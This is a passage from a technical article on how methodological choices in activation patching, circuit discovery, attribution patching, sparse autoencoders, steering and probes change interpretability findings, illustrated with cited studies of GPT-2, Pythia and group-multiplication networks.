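| Negative name movers, which lower the right answer's score | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Induction heads, which also help to detect repetition | 2 | 1 | 1 |
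| Total | 13 | 6 | 6 |

The two methods found at most four of the same heads. Both also missed most of the name movers, the heads that act most directly on the answer, probably because Zhang and Nanda had corrupted the second "John". When they corrupted the first "John" and "Mary" instead, almost every combination of method and measure found all three name movers.

Zhang and Nanda prefer replacement because noise gives the model input unlike anything in its training. On clean prompts, the name movers put 0.58 of their attention on the right name. Under noise, they split their attention between the two names (0.26 and 0.21). Replacement kept the usual pattern but with the names swapped. Restoring the S-inhibition heads recovered the full logit difference under replacement but only about half of it under noise. Noise also made one head that helps with the task look harmful. Zhang and Nanda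 call this evidence tentative, and it comes from one small model, but it suggests that noise damages the mechanism as well as removing the information.

### How the output measure hides a component

Zhang and Nanda detected one negative name mover, head 11.10 (head 10 in layer 11), when they measured logit difference but not when they measured probability, although they used the same corrupted prompts. After token replacement, the model gave the original answer an average probability of only 0.03. Probability can't fall below zero, so patching could lower it by at most 0.03 on average, a limit that doesn't apply to logit difference. Heads had an average effect of 0.003 with a standard deviation of 0.015, and the threshold for detecting a harmful head was two standard deviations below that average, at −0.027. Head 11.10 scored −0.022. To be detected, it would have had to remove nearly all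 of the remaining probability.

The measure also affected where in the sentence factual recall seemed to happen. Zhang and Nanda divided the total MLP effect at the subject's last token by the total at its middle tokens.

| Corruption | Ratio by probability | Ratio by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Token replacement | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Gaussian noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

With noise, the last token appears more important when the measure is probability, while the middle tokens appear more important when it is logit difference. Readers of a study that reported only one measure would not have seen this disagreement.

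Patching several layers at once can also exaggerate a location's importance. With windows of three, five and ten layers, the joint effect peaked at 1.4 to 1.75 times the sum of the single-layer effects. Zhang and Nanda suggest that a window may block corrupted information, or that its layers may do something together that none does alone. In either case, a peak for a window is not evidence about its middle layer.

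### What each direction of patching can show

Denoising copies clean activations into a corrupted run to test whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising copies corrupted activations into a clean run to test whether the component is necessary to maintain it. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses two imaginary circuits to show why these are different questions.

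Suppose component C produces the right output only if both A and B are working. Denoising A alone doesn't restore the output, because B is still corrupted, and the same holds for denoising B alone. Noising either one breaks the output, so noising finds all three components while denoising finds only C. Now suppose C needs just one of A and B. Noising A alone doesn't break the output, because B still works, and the same holds for noising B alone. Denoising either one restores the output, so denoising finds all three components while noising finds only C.

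Real models contain something like the second arrangement. When researchers ablate a name mover head in the IOI circuit, a backup head partly compensates, which makes the original look less important than it is. In a study that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, such backups restored about 70% of the lost effect. The remaining 30% may still be visible, but a strict threshold could exclude the component.

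Patching also reveals only components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. If the clean prompt is about Angela Merkel and the corrupted one is about Joe Biden, patching can find components that distinguish the two leaders, but not one that recognizes political leaders in general, because that component does the same thing in both runs. Pairing the Colosseum prompt with an Italian version of it would reveal components that respond to the language of the text, while pairing it with a prompt about the Louvre would reveal components that respond to the landmark. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend small differences between prompts for exploring a model and a wide range of prompts for confirming a circuit.

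### One published circuit, many faithfulness scores

Wang and colleagues reported that their indirect object identification (IOI) circuit recovered 87% of GPT-2 small's logit difference. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) tested the same circuit in a different way. They also compared the methods of seven earlier studies and found that no two were the same.

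The original test ablated whole heads outside the circuit, at particular positions in the sentence, by substituting their average activation over other prompts. Each change that Miller and colleagues made moved the score:

| Change to the test | Effect on faithfulness |
|---|---|
| Ablate connections instead of whole heads | Much higher, with a median well over 100% when positions are kept separate |
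| Use activations from another prompt instead of averages | Lower, though the difference was statistically clear only for whole heads |
| Ignore which positions belong to the circuit | Lower |
| Average over more prompts | Higher |
| Name the recipient first in the sentence, instead of the giver | Lower |

Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections, so testing connections matches their claim better than testing heads. The median above 100% on that test is awkward for that claim, because it means the circuit overshoots the model it is meant to reproduce.

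A circuit's faithfulness score also depends on whether researchers average the logit differences before or after calculating percentages. Suppose that the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Averaging first gives 2.5 for both, a faithfulness of 100%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and Miller and colleagues found that the other order gave substantially higher scores. Some individual prompts scored tens of thousands of percent, which can happen when the full model's logit difference is close to zero. The circuit matched the model poorly on many single sentences, even though averaging first gave a score of 87%.

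The threshold for including components has a similar effect. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024), a study of how models read temporarily ambiguous sentences, reports circuits with faithfulness from 0.07 to 3.48, where 1 is a perfect match. Lowering the threshold admitted more components and brought the scores slowly but unevenly towards 1.

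These tests can disagree even when the true circuit is known. Miller and colleagues used tiny transformers that a program had compiled from known algorithms. One of them calculates what share of the characters so far are the letter x. A connection in it carries information about position, which is the same for every input. Replacing the connection's activation with one from another input changes nothing, so by that test the connection is outside the circuit, but replacing it with zero destroys the information, so by that test it is inside.

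Each answer is right for a different definition of the task. An earlier evaluation used the zero-ablation circuit as the ground truth for search algorithms that replaced activations with those from other inputs, and this mismatch lowered their scores. Miller and colleagues used a ground truth that matched the algorithms' ablation method and adapted two of the three algorithms to rank connections. All three then recovered the circuit perfectly. A faithfulness score, like a Rockwell hardness number, needs to be reported with the procedure used to measure it.

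### A faster approximation and its errors

Activation patching needs a separate run for each component, which becomes too expensive in a large model. Researchers therefore often use attribution patching, which estimates the effects from a single backward pass, the calculation that training uses to find how the output responds to small internal changes. If M is the output measure, a is a component's activation and δ is the change that a patch would make, then:

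true effect = M(a + δ) − M(a)

estimate = ∇M(a) · δ

The gradient ∇M(a) is the slope of M at the starting point, so the estimate follows a straight line. For example, if M(a) = a² and the patch raises a from 1 to 2, the true effect is 2² − 1² = 3. The slope at a = 1 is 2, so the estimate is 2 × (2 − 1) = 2.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of attribution patching's error to curvature in the network between the patched component and the output. Earlier fixes corrected for the curvature of the component itself. Across three model families, the full network's curvature was 2 to 66 times as large as the component's, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting with the component's curvature produced errors above 750%, which was worse than leaving the estimate uncorrected.

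Their correction adds ½δᵀHδ, where H describes how the slope of M changes with the activation. In the a² example, H is 2, so the correction is 1 and the corrected estimate is exactly 3. In real networks, some error remains, which Zhang and Wang reduce by splitting a large patch into several steps. Doubling the number of steps cuts the bound on the remaining error to a quarter but doubles the computation.

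Zhang and Wang also define a reliability score, the size of the correction divided by the size of the original estimate. An estimate with a score near zero is probably safe, but when the score is near one, the error may be as large as the estimate, which may even have the wrong sign. They propose screening every component using little compute, then correcting only those with high scores. But calculating the score already requires the one-step correction, so flagging components mainly saves work when the correction takes several steps.

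The five-step version reduced the error on Llama-3.1-8B by 82% in the best case. On smaller models it matched or beat Integrated Gradients, an established alternative, and in the hardest setting it was more accurate with less than a third of the compute. The corrected estimates also recovered more of the known heads in the IOI circuit and in a circuit for comparing numbers.

The correction recovers the result that activation patching would have given with the same prompts and measure. If head 11.10 doesn't show up when the output is measured by probability, it won't show up in a perfect estimate of the change in probability either. The correction also treats components one at a time, so it can't detect a backup head that matters only when another is missing. A fingerprint for a circuit study should therefore record whether the effects are exact or estimated, as well as how the researchers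 corrupted the prompts and measured the output.

### Two explanations of the same small network

In these examples, a change of protocol changed the finding. In a dispute about networks that combine permutations, both sides began with the same experiment. Five objects can be rearranged in 120 ways, called permutations, and performing one permutation after another gives a permutation that is also among the 120. The network receives a pair of permutations, a and b, and must output their product, ab. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026), which reuses the set-up, trains on 40% of the 14,400 possible pairs and tests on the other 8,640. The network has one hidden layer of neurons. Each neuron adds a number derived from a to one derived from b, then outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise.

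*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) concluded that the network multiplies matrices taken from a representation, which assigns a matrix to each permutation so that multiplying the matrices corresponds to combining the permutations. On this account, the network looks up the matrices for a and b, multiplies them, and compares the product with the matrix for every possible answer.

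In Chughtai and colleagues' main network, two representations explained 84.8% of the variation in the logits. When the researchers removed the part of the hidden layer's activity that matched the larger representation's product matrix, the network's loss, its measure of error, rose from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than guessing. They found similar patterns in networks trained on six other groups, which are mathematical systems whose elements can be combined.

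Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the experiment and reached a different conclusion. They found that the numbers entering each neuron took only a few distinct values and were constant across cosets, which are sets such as all the permutations that send object 1 to place 5. In a typical neuron, the contributions from a and b cancel when the product belongs to one such set. Twenty-five such tests, one for each object and place, are enough to identify any permutation without matrix multiplication.

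Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on permutations of five objects. Removing the neurons that did not fit the coset pattern left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the networks. They argued that most of Chughtai and colleagues' evidence was also consistent with a network that uses cosets. For example, a network that counts the cosets shared by ab and a possible answer would produce logits that correlate with the representations. They could not find the matrices or their multiplication in the network, except for the simplest representation, which records only whether a permutation is odd or even.

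### How both could be partly right

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024), Wu, Jaburi and colleagues trained 100 networks on the same task and found both patterns in all of them. They attribute this to the neurons' use of a small set of vectors, which each permutation rearranges. For the most common large representation, these vectors are five evenly spaced points on a sphere in four dimensions. The representation's matrices move the points, which accounts for the pattern that Chughtai and colleagues saw. Many permutations move a given point to the same place, so they all give a neuron the same input, which accounts for the cosets.

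This also explains why networks learn one four-dimensional representation much more often than another of the same size, as Chughtai and colleagues had found. The smallest suitable set has 5 vectors for the common representation and 10 for the rare one. A circuit needs a neuron for every pair of vectors, so the common representation takes 25 neurons and the rare one takes 100.

Wu and colleagues tested the explanations by turning them into programs that guarantee a minimum accuracy for a network. Without an explanation, a program has to check every input pair, but a good explanation lets it skip some of that work. Checking every pair took 2.20 seconds on average. The program based on their own explanation took 0.75 seconds and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the 100 networks, but it guaranteed nothing for about half. The program based on cosets guaranteed nothing for any network.

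Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a guarantee of zero doesn't refute the coset account, because translating an informal explanation into a program involves choices of its own. But when they inspected the networks on which their own program failed, they found that many did depart from their explanation, for example by lacking neurons for some pairs of vectors.

They also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions, such as swapping the encodings of a and b or reversing the sign of one of them, on a network that the coset explanation could not fit. The results went in the same direction as before, so passing these interventions was weak support for the coset explanation, although failing them could have counted against it.

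### Would a fingerprint have exposed the disagreement?

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* presents this dispute as a case of two studies whose methods made them "incomparable". That is too strong. Stander and colleagues describe their experimental set-up as identical to the earlier one, and Wu and colleagues compare the two explanations directly. The methods differed in the analysis:

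| | Chughtai and colleagues | Stander and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Main measurement | How much of the activity lies along a representation | How little a neuron's input varies within a coset |
| What they removed | Directions in the activations, weights and logits | Whole neurons |
| Other interventions | Replacing neurons with calculated matrix entries | Swapping encodings, reversing signs, adding noise, changing the neurons' output rule |
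| Networks | One in detail, then four for each group and architecture | 128 for five objects and 100 for six |

Fingerprints of the task and architecture would have matched, and readers could have correctly concluded that the two accounts were about the same kind of network. If the fingerprints had covered the analysis, they would have differed, and readers would have known to look at the measurements. Readers still couldn't have learned from either kind of fingerprint that the two patterns come from one structure, because discovering that required a new mathematical idea. Random seeds don't explain the dispute, since Wu and colleagues found both patterns in every network they trained.

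The two teams therefore disagreed mainly about interpretation. Both saw activity concentrated on particular representations, but they differed over whether this meant that the network was multiplying matrices. Stander and colleagues report that they found no evidence of the multiplication, and also that they did not repeat all of the original ablations. If both teams had published each calculation as a separate entry with its own hash, readers could at least have seen which of the original tests had failed when repeated and which had not been repeated.

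## Would two analysts with different protocols reach the same explanation?

Two competent analysts can easily reach different explanations of the same behaviour. In a 2026 study of one small language model, two analysis protocols picked at random led to different statements about how the model works 73% of the time. That figure includes comparisons between circuits of very different sizes, and it falls to about 27% when the circuits are the same size. Different circuits also don't necessarily mean different mechanisms, because circuits that share few connections can perform a task about equally well.

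### Running every defensible analysis

Psychologists faced this problem before machine learning researchers did. Analysts of an experiment must decide which participants to exclude, how to group the rest and what to adjust for. In 2011 Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn argued that analysts who don't disclose these decisions can present almost anything as significant. In 2016 Steegen and colleagues proposed multiverse analysis, in which the analyst lists the defensible options for each choice, runs the analysis under every combination and reports all the results. Each combination is called a specification, so three choices with two options each give eight specifications. In 2020 Simonsohn and colleagues described the specification curve, a chart that puts the results in order and shows the choices behind each one beneath it.

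In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Ajay Pravin Mahale applies this method to circuits. He starts from the European Union's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk AI systems to file documentation covering, among other things, the system's "general logic". If a provider files a circuit as evidence, a second analyst with the same model and software should be able to file a compatible one.

Mahale studied GPT-2 small on the indirect object identification task, as Wang and colleagues had. He varied seven choices: the objective that guides the search, the ablation method, the prompt corruption method, the output metric, the size threshold, the prompt variant, and the random seed, which here determines the sample of prompts. Every option came from a published implementation. Two of the seven ablation methods do not use the corrupted prompts, so ablation and corruption together gave 22 combinations.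 Combining these with seven objectives, four metrics, three thresholds, two prompt variants and five seeds gave 18,480 specifications. Every run with one of the objectives crashed because of an error in the software library, which left 15,840.

A program then turned each circuit into a short standard statement. In the main version, the statement gives the part of the model where the circuit is concentrated (early, middle or late layers) and its size class (sparse, moderate or distributed). Mahale did not use a language model for this step because its variation would have been impossible to separate from that of the circuits. He fixed the program and the criteria for success before the main run. Statements came from 7,561 specifications, and in the other 8,279 the threshold rule selected no circuit.

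### How often the statement changes

Mahale's main measure is the flip rate, the probability that two different specifications, picked at random, give different statements. If N is the number of specifications and n is the number that give a particular statement, then:

flip rate = 1 − Σ n(n − 1) / (N(N − 1))

where the sum runs over all the statements. Suppose that ten specifications produce three statements, with five giving the first, three the second and two the third. There are 45 possible pairs of specifications. Ten pairs agree on the first statement, three on the second and one on the third, so the other 31 disagree and the flip rate is 31/45, or 0.69. The modal share, which is the proportion that gives the commonest statement, is 0.5.

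An authority can also use the modal share to decide whether evidence is stable enough to file. It chooses what share of specifications may disagree with the most common statement. If it allows 20%, at least 80% must agree. The provider must declare in advance which choices are defensible, but the authority doesn't have to decide which one is right.

In the real data, the flip rate was 73.2% and the modal share was 41.1%, far below the 80% that the loosest of Mahale's tolerances requires. With nine possible statements, the flip rate could not have exceeded about 89%, which would have meant that all nine were equally common. Even the simplest kind of statement he tried, which had only two versions, had a modal share of 72.9%. The nine statements divided as follows:

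| Where the circuit is concentrated | Sparse | Moderate | Distributed | All sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early layers | 6.3% | 0.5% | 41.1% | 47.9% |
| Middle layers | 3.6% | 3.7% | 1.2% | 8.5% |
| Late layers | 28.5% | 8.7% | 6.5% | 43.6% |

The most common statement places the behaviour in early layers and the second most common places it in late layers. Mahale calls this a contradiction, but both statements could be true of the same model, because the first describes large circuits and the second describes small ones. A short list of the most important connections could lie mainly in late layers even if a much longer list that starts with the same connections lay mainly in early ones. Someone who read only one statement would still get the wrong idea about where to look.

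### The choice that matters most

A regulator might hope to solve the problem by making everyone agree on one setting. Mahale calculated the flip rate among specifications that share each choice.

| Choice held the same | Flip rate that remains | Reduction in points |
|---|---|---|
| Output metric | 59.4% | 13.8 |
| Ablation method | 70.1% | 3.0 |
| Search objective | 70.2% | 3.0 |
| Size threshold | 70.7% | 2.5 |
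| Corruption | 70.9% | 2.2 |
| Prompt variant | 72.3% | 0.8 |
| Seed | 73.1% | 0.1 |

The output metric has by far the largest effect on the statement, but it accounts for only 0.7% of the variation in the logarithm of circuit size. The combination of ablation method and corruption accounts for 78.8%. Mahale concludes that a standards body that looked only at the circuits would standardize the ablation method, which would fix almost none of the disagreement between filings.

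His conclusion holds for the ablation method alone, but the 78.8% is for ablation and corruption combined, and the table shows only the effect of fixing one choice at a time. Since the size of a circuit strongly affects the statement about it, fixing both choices together could reduce the flip rate by much more than the 3.0 and 2.2 points in the table.

### Comparing circuits of different sizes

The smallest circuits had 10 connections and the largest had 10,000, nearly a third of the model's 32,491. Mahale found that this range had distorted three of his pooled statistics, including the flip rate. The flip rate was 73.2% overall but 27.5% among pairs of circuits with the same number of connections. It was 27.1% when he also removed the size class from the statement, still above the 20% he had set in advance as the threshold for instability.

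The lower figure needs as much care as the higher one, because the 2,692 circuits at the two largest sizes pull the average down. At each of those sizes, every circuit produced the same statement. At every size below 5,000 connections, the flip rate was between 34% and 58%.

Size also distorted the comparison with chance. Mahale drew random sets of connections with the same mix of sizes as the discovered circuits and put them through the same program. Their pooled flip rate was 67.7%, which made the discovered circuits look less consistent than random ones. But a random set of 1,000 or more connections touches all 156 attention heads and MLPs in the model, so it always gets the same statement. Once he compared sets of equal size, the order reversed, with 27.5% for discovered circuits and 42.3% for random ones. These are the flip rates at five of the ten sizes:

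| Connections | Discovered circuits | Flip rate, discovered | Flip rate, random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,492 | 45% | 73% |
| 100 | 242 | 58% | 66% |
| 500 | 236 | 43% | 14% |
| 2,000 | 312 | 57% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 2,067 | 0% | 0% |

The discovered circuits are more consistent than random sets up to 200 connections. Between 500 and 2,000, random sets are more consistent, but only because they touch nearly everything.

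The third distorted statistic was the gap between how often statements differed and how often circuits differed in correctness. Overall, statements differed in 73.2% of pairs, while one circuit was right and the other wrong on only 39.7% of examples, which suggests that the statements exaggerate the differences between circuits. When size was held fixed, however, the gap fell short of Mahale's 10-point threshold at six of the ten sizes. At five of those six, it was negative, meaning that the circuits differed in correctness more often than the statements differed.

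The low overlap between circuits has a similar cause. The usual measure, the Jaccard index, is the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in either. The median for Mahale's pairs was 4%. But a circuit of 10 connections can't have an overlap of more than 0.1% with a circuit of 10,000, even if the larger circuit contains all 10. By his published counts, about 47% of pairs were so unequal in size that their overlap could not have exceeded 4%. The median therefore shows little about whether circuits of similar size agree.

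### Would a competent analyst file these circuits?

The flip rate is meant to describe disagreement between competent analysts, so it matters whether competent analysts would have accepted these circuits. Many of the circuits perform poorly, with accuracy rising from 51% for the smallest to 95% for the largest. If a correct answer means preferring the right name to the other one, as is usual for this task, 51% is no better than guessing. The smallest circuits, with 10 connections each, supplied a third of all the statements, and an analyst who checked one would probably have rejected it.

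A strict accuracy requirement might remove much of the disagreement, because the largest circuits all led to the same statement within each size. But those circuits contain 15% to 31% of the model's connections, so a statement about them would be consistent without explaining much.

The 52.3% of specifications that produced nothing also affected the result, because they were spread unevenly among the metrics. The threshold rule discarded 0.3% of specifications that used comprehensiveness, which measures the effect of removing a circuit, and 77.9% of those that used sufficiency, which measures how well the circuit does alone. Comprehensiveness supplied 52% of the statements instead of the intended quarter. The flip rate is still 59.4% when everyone uses the same metric, but more than three quarters of the pairs used to calculate it come from comprehensiveness, so it mostly describes disagreement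 under that metric. Mahale disclosed the imbalance before he fixed his plan and chose not to adjust for it afterwards.

He also chose how to turn circuits into statements, and another analyst might have chosen differently. The result is not very sensitive to his size classes. Ten alternatives, including halving or doubling every boundary, gave flip rates from 57.3% to 77.2%, and the lowest rate came when the statement left out size. But he did not test statements about what the components do, such as "these heads copy a name to the output", which could be true of two circuits in different layers.

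The study has a single author and covers one small model and one task. Mahale planned to repeat it on a second model, Pythia-160m, with 924 circuit searches, but had not done so by 12 August 2026, the date on the text.

### Different circuits that do the same job

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) present the strongest challenge to reading different circuits as different explanations. They kept the method and the task the same and changed only the words in the prompts. In the copying task, the model sees a sequence such as A B C D, then some unrelated words, then A B C, and should continue with D. They used words from four frequency bands, from rarer to more common in the model's training data, and a fifth set that mixed all four.

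They searched for a circuit three times per condition in each of five open Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits. The search tool, ACDC, removes connections one by one as long as the output barely changes. In the largest model, two circuits from the same band overlapped by 38.5% on average, and two from different bands by 36.6%. The difference is small but statistically reliable, so the words influenced which connections ACDC kept. A researcher who saw only the circuits might conclude that the model handles rare and common words by different mechanisms.

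To test that conclusion, Bayat Makou and colleagues started with the connections found in all five conditions, then added those found in only one band's circuits. Extra connections that were specialized for rare words should have helped mainly with rare words. In the largest model, the extra connections raised accuracy by 75.6 points on their own band and by 73.3 points on the others, which is 97% as much. Across the five models, this ratio ranged from 81% to 97%. Adding the same number of random connections raised accuracy by no more than about 3 points.

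The connections common to all five conditions were not enough alone. In the largest model, they kept only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy. Adding those found in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the gap in every model except the smallest. Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest that the model has several routes for the same computation and that, because the tool has to discard something at each step, small differences in the data determine which route it keeps.

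To check that their procedure could detect different mechanisms, the researchers also trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from a memorized table after another. In six of these networks, ablation confirmed that the two rules relied on different components. The procedure found circuits for the two rules that overlapped by 21% on average, compared with 79% for repeated searches on one rule. The extra connections for one rule did not help with the other.

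The result depends on testing individual connections. Many studies instead keep every outgoing connection from any component in the circuit, which lets information travel along routes that the search had excluded. Under that method, the common connections scored 22 to 85 points higher, and an incomplete circuit could look almost perfect.

Some of the evidence is weaker than the title suggests. In the largest model, circuits found with rarer words scored 92.1% on more common words, but circuits found with common words scored only 71.7% on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this gap to the larger size of the circuits for rarer words, but it means the circuits were not fully interchangeable. The ablation method also matters. When they replaced activations with averages instead of values from corrupted prompts, the 97% for the largest model fell to 66%, although the underlying difference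 was not statistically significant. A smaller test on subject-verb agreement gave 94% to 99%.

### Do the circuits get the same examples right?

Mahale argues that his circuits are not just different versions of one mechanism, because interchangeable circuits should succeed and fail on the same examples, and his do not. He measured this with Cohen's kappa, which compares how often two circuits agree with how often they would agree by chance, given their accuracies. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. His circuits agreed on 60% of examples, but kappa was only 0.015, and it stayed below 0.05 at every size.

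This reply is weaker than it looks. If two circuits are each right 95% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, kappa will be zero even though they agree on about 90.5% of examples. They could still produce their many correct answers in the same way. For the smallest circuits, which are right about half the time, a kappa near zero may show only that both are guessing. Mahale also doesn't specify whether all the circuits were tested on the same examples. His seeds select the prompts, and comparing answers to different prompts would by itself push kappa towards zero.

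The circuits in the copying study might not pass this test either. Bayat Makou and colleagues report that pairs of circuits agreed on 78% to 93% of examples in the four larger models, which they take as a sign that the circuits behave alike. But the circuits' average accuracy was 88% to 96%, and circuits that accurate would agree about as often (on roughly 79% to 92% of examples) even if their mistakes were unrelated. Their case therefore rests on the transfer tests. Mahale did not run equivalent tests, so it is unknown whether his circuits share a mechanism.

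The two studies also varied different things, so both could be right. Bayat Makou and colleagues changed the words and kept the method, while Mahale mostly changed the method and kept the task. Even if all of Mahale's circuits carried out one computation, two providers could still file documents that locate it in different layers, and an auditor could not tell from them that they described the same computation.

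### Repeating one protocol on slightly different data

Analysts who agree on every setting may still get different circuits if their data differ. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured this for GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B on three tasks: indirect object identification, subject-verb agreement, and naming a year later than the one in the prompt. They made 100 bootstrap resamples of the data and searched for a circuit with each one. A bootstrap resample is the same size as the original dataset but drawn with replacement, so some examples appear several times and others not at all.

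| Change to the data | Average overlap between circuits | Answers that differ from the full model's |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap resampling | 56% | 44% |
| New dataset from the same kind of source | 79% | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 80% | 15% |

The rows are not perfectly comparable, because the subject-verb task had no paraphrased version. Still, an overlap of 56% shows that just reweighting the same examples changed a large part of the circuit. Méloux and colleagues trace this to the scores of individual connections. In GPT-2 small, the exact effect of a connection typically varied from prompt to prompt by about half its average size. With a common fast approximation, the variation was often larger than the average. A few prompts can therefore move a connection near the cut-off into or out of the circuit.

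Changing the settings had an even larger effect. On the year task, with the instruction-tuned Llama model, one combination of settings gave a circuit of 28 connections and another gave one of 10. The two circuits shared three connections, an overlap of 8.6%. The first gave a different answer from the full model on 19% of prompts and the second on 20%, so their performance gave almost no reason to prefer either one. On indirect object identification, the circuits for the same model gave a different answer from the full model on 69% to 82% of prompts. Differences among those circuits matter less because none of them reproduces the model's behaviour.

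Méloux and colleagues recommend that researchers who publish a circuit also report the average overlap from at least 100 resamples, and they tentatively suggest 80% as the minimum for calling the circuit stable. Their own bootstrap average is well below 80%. A circuit could meet this standard and still be wrong, because a biased method may produce the same error every time.

### When more data would not settle it

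This kind of instability may shrink with more prompts or better approximations. Méloux and colleagues distinguish it from non-identifiability, in which several explanations satisfy every test, so even unlimited data could not single one out. Their measurements are consistent with non-identifiability but don't prove it.

The clearest evidence for non-identifiability comes from networks small enough for researchers to check every possibility. Bayat Makou and colleagues describe an earlier study of such networks, trained on Boolean functions, which turn true-or-false inputs into a true-or-false output. The researchers tried both usual ways of explaining a network. When they looked for a circuit first and then worked out what it did, they found multiple error-free circuits and multiple interpretations of each. When they started from an algorithm and looked for it in the network, more than one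 algorithm passed the causal tests. The number of valid explanations grew dramatically with network size.

Nobody can run such an exhaustive search on a language model, because even GPT-2 small's 32,491 connections allow 2^32,491 possible circuits. Two analysts who find different circuits can run each circuit on the other's prompts, as Bayat Makou and colleagues did. If either circuit fails, they have found a real difference between the two. If both succeed, the analysts still can't tell whether they have found two descriptions of one mechanism or two mechanisms that give the same answers.

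## Do the same problems affect sparse autoencoders, steering and probes?

The same problems affect all three. A sparse autoencoder's features depend on its random seed and the amount of training data, and the effect of steering depends on its strength. A probe can seem to find new information only because of the rule used to select which version to keep. As with benchmark scores, averaging over seeds reduces variation within a protocol but not between protocols.

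### What the three methods do

A sparse autoencoder rewrites a model's activation h, a long list of numbers from one layer, as a sum of a few features out of many:

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The encoder W_enc calculates how active each feature is, and the function σ sets most of these values to zero. Each column of the decoder W_dec is one feature's direction. The reconstruction ĥ is the sum of the active features' directions, each weighted by how active the feature is. Training brings ĥ close to h while keeping few features active. Researchers then label each feature by reading the texts that activate it most.

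In steering, a researcher adds c·d to the activations h while the model generates text, where d is a direction of length 1 and c is the strength. The direction often comes from a sparse autoencoder, and a negative c suppresses the feature that d represents. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a label, such as whether a request is harmful, from the activations. An accurate probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it.

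| Method | Choices that a result depends on |
|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | Model, layer, number of features, sparsity rule, training text and its amount, seed, rule for matching features |
| Steering | Layer, source of the direction, strength, one direction or several, token positions, prompts, test of whether the text still makes sense |
| Probe | Layer, token position, labels, data split, type of classifier, regularization, stopping rule, control task |

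### How often a feature comes back

Features have no fixed order, so comparing two autoencoders requires a matching rule. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, used the Hungarian algorithm, which pairs the features of the two autoencoders one-to-one to make their total similarity as high as possible. They measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. They matched encoder and decoder directions separately, and counted a feature as shared only if it had the same partner in both matchings and both cosines were at least 0.7.

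Two autoencoders for one layer of Pythia-160M, trained from different random seeds on the same text in the same order, shared 42% of their 32,768 features. For Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features, the overlap was 30%. Training with more seeds raised the share of matched features only slowly. With nine Pythia autoencoders, about 35% of the features in any one still had no match in the other eight. Some of these unmatched features had clear, accurate explanations, so a single training run misses features a researcher would want to know about.

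Overlap fell with more features or more of them active at once, and rose with longer training. It was higher for autoencoders with a general penalty on activity than for TopK autoencoders, which keep a fixed number of the most active features.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK autoencoders on GPT-2 and counted a feature as recurring if any decoder direction in the other autoencoder had a cosine of at least 0.7 with it. The average feature recurred in about 75% of the other runs, though most features recurred in either nearly every run or almost none. The gap between 42% and 75% is more likely due to differences in model, layer and number of features than to the matching rule. This rule looks more lenient than the one-to-one rule, but both teams also tried the other way of choosing partners and got nearly the same matches.

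### Similar reconstruction, different features

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, changed the amount of training data. They compared autoencoders trained on activations from 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with one trained on 500 million, using Paulo and Belrose's rule. These are their results for Gemma-2-2B with two types of autoencoder:

| Training tokens | BatchTopK, same partner | BatchTopK, shared | ReLU, same partner | ReLU, shared |
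|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 67% | 2% | 76% | 28% |
| 25 million | 80% | 17% | 83% | 41% |
| 50 million | 83% | 29% | 85% | 47% |

"Same partner" means the encoder and decoder matchings agreed, and "shared" also requires both cosine similarities to exceed 0.7. Reconstruction was only modestly worse with 5 million tokens than with 500 million, and with 25 or 50 million it was generally very close to the 500 million result.

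These percentages may be higher than they would be with independent seeds. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print, the matched features have the same position number in both autoencoders. With thousands of features, that would be very unlikely unless both autoencoders started from the same random weights. Paulo and Belrose similarly suspect that features in Gemma Scope, a public collection of autoencoders, were easier to match across layers because all the autoencoders started from one seed.

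Good reconstruction doesn't settle which features are right. For example, three perpendicular lines are enough to locate any point in a room. A second perpendicular set, tilted so that each line has cosines of 2/3, 2/3 and −1/3 with the lines in the first, works equally well. All of these cosines are below 0.7, so the matching rule would find no features in common. An autoencoder also has to keep few features active, but this helps to choose between the sets only if the activations are sparser along one set than the other. Ghosh and colleagues prove that two autoencoders will converge on the same features with more data if, among other conditions, the best solution is unique apart from the order of the features and training finds it.

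Gerasimov and colleagues found that GPT-2's unstable features rarely recur individually, but that together they occupy much the same region of activation space in every run. This region has fewer effective dimensions than the one the stable features occupy. Unstable features also matter less individually, since removing them damaged the reconstruction far less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many to allow for their lower activity. A researcher who labels an unstable feature is probably describing how one run divides a region that other runs divide differently.

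### Does removing a matched feature have the same effect?

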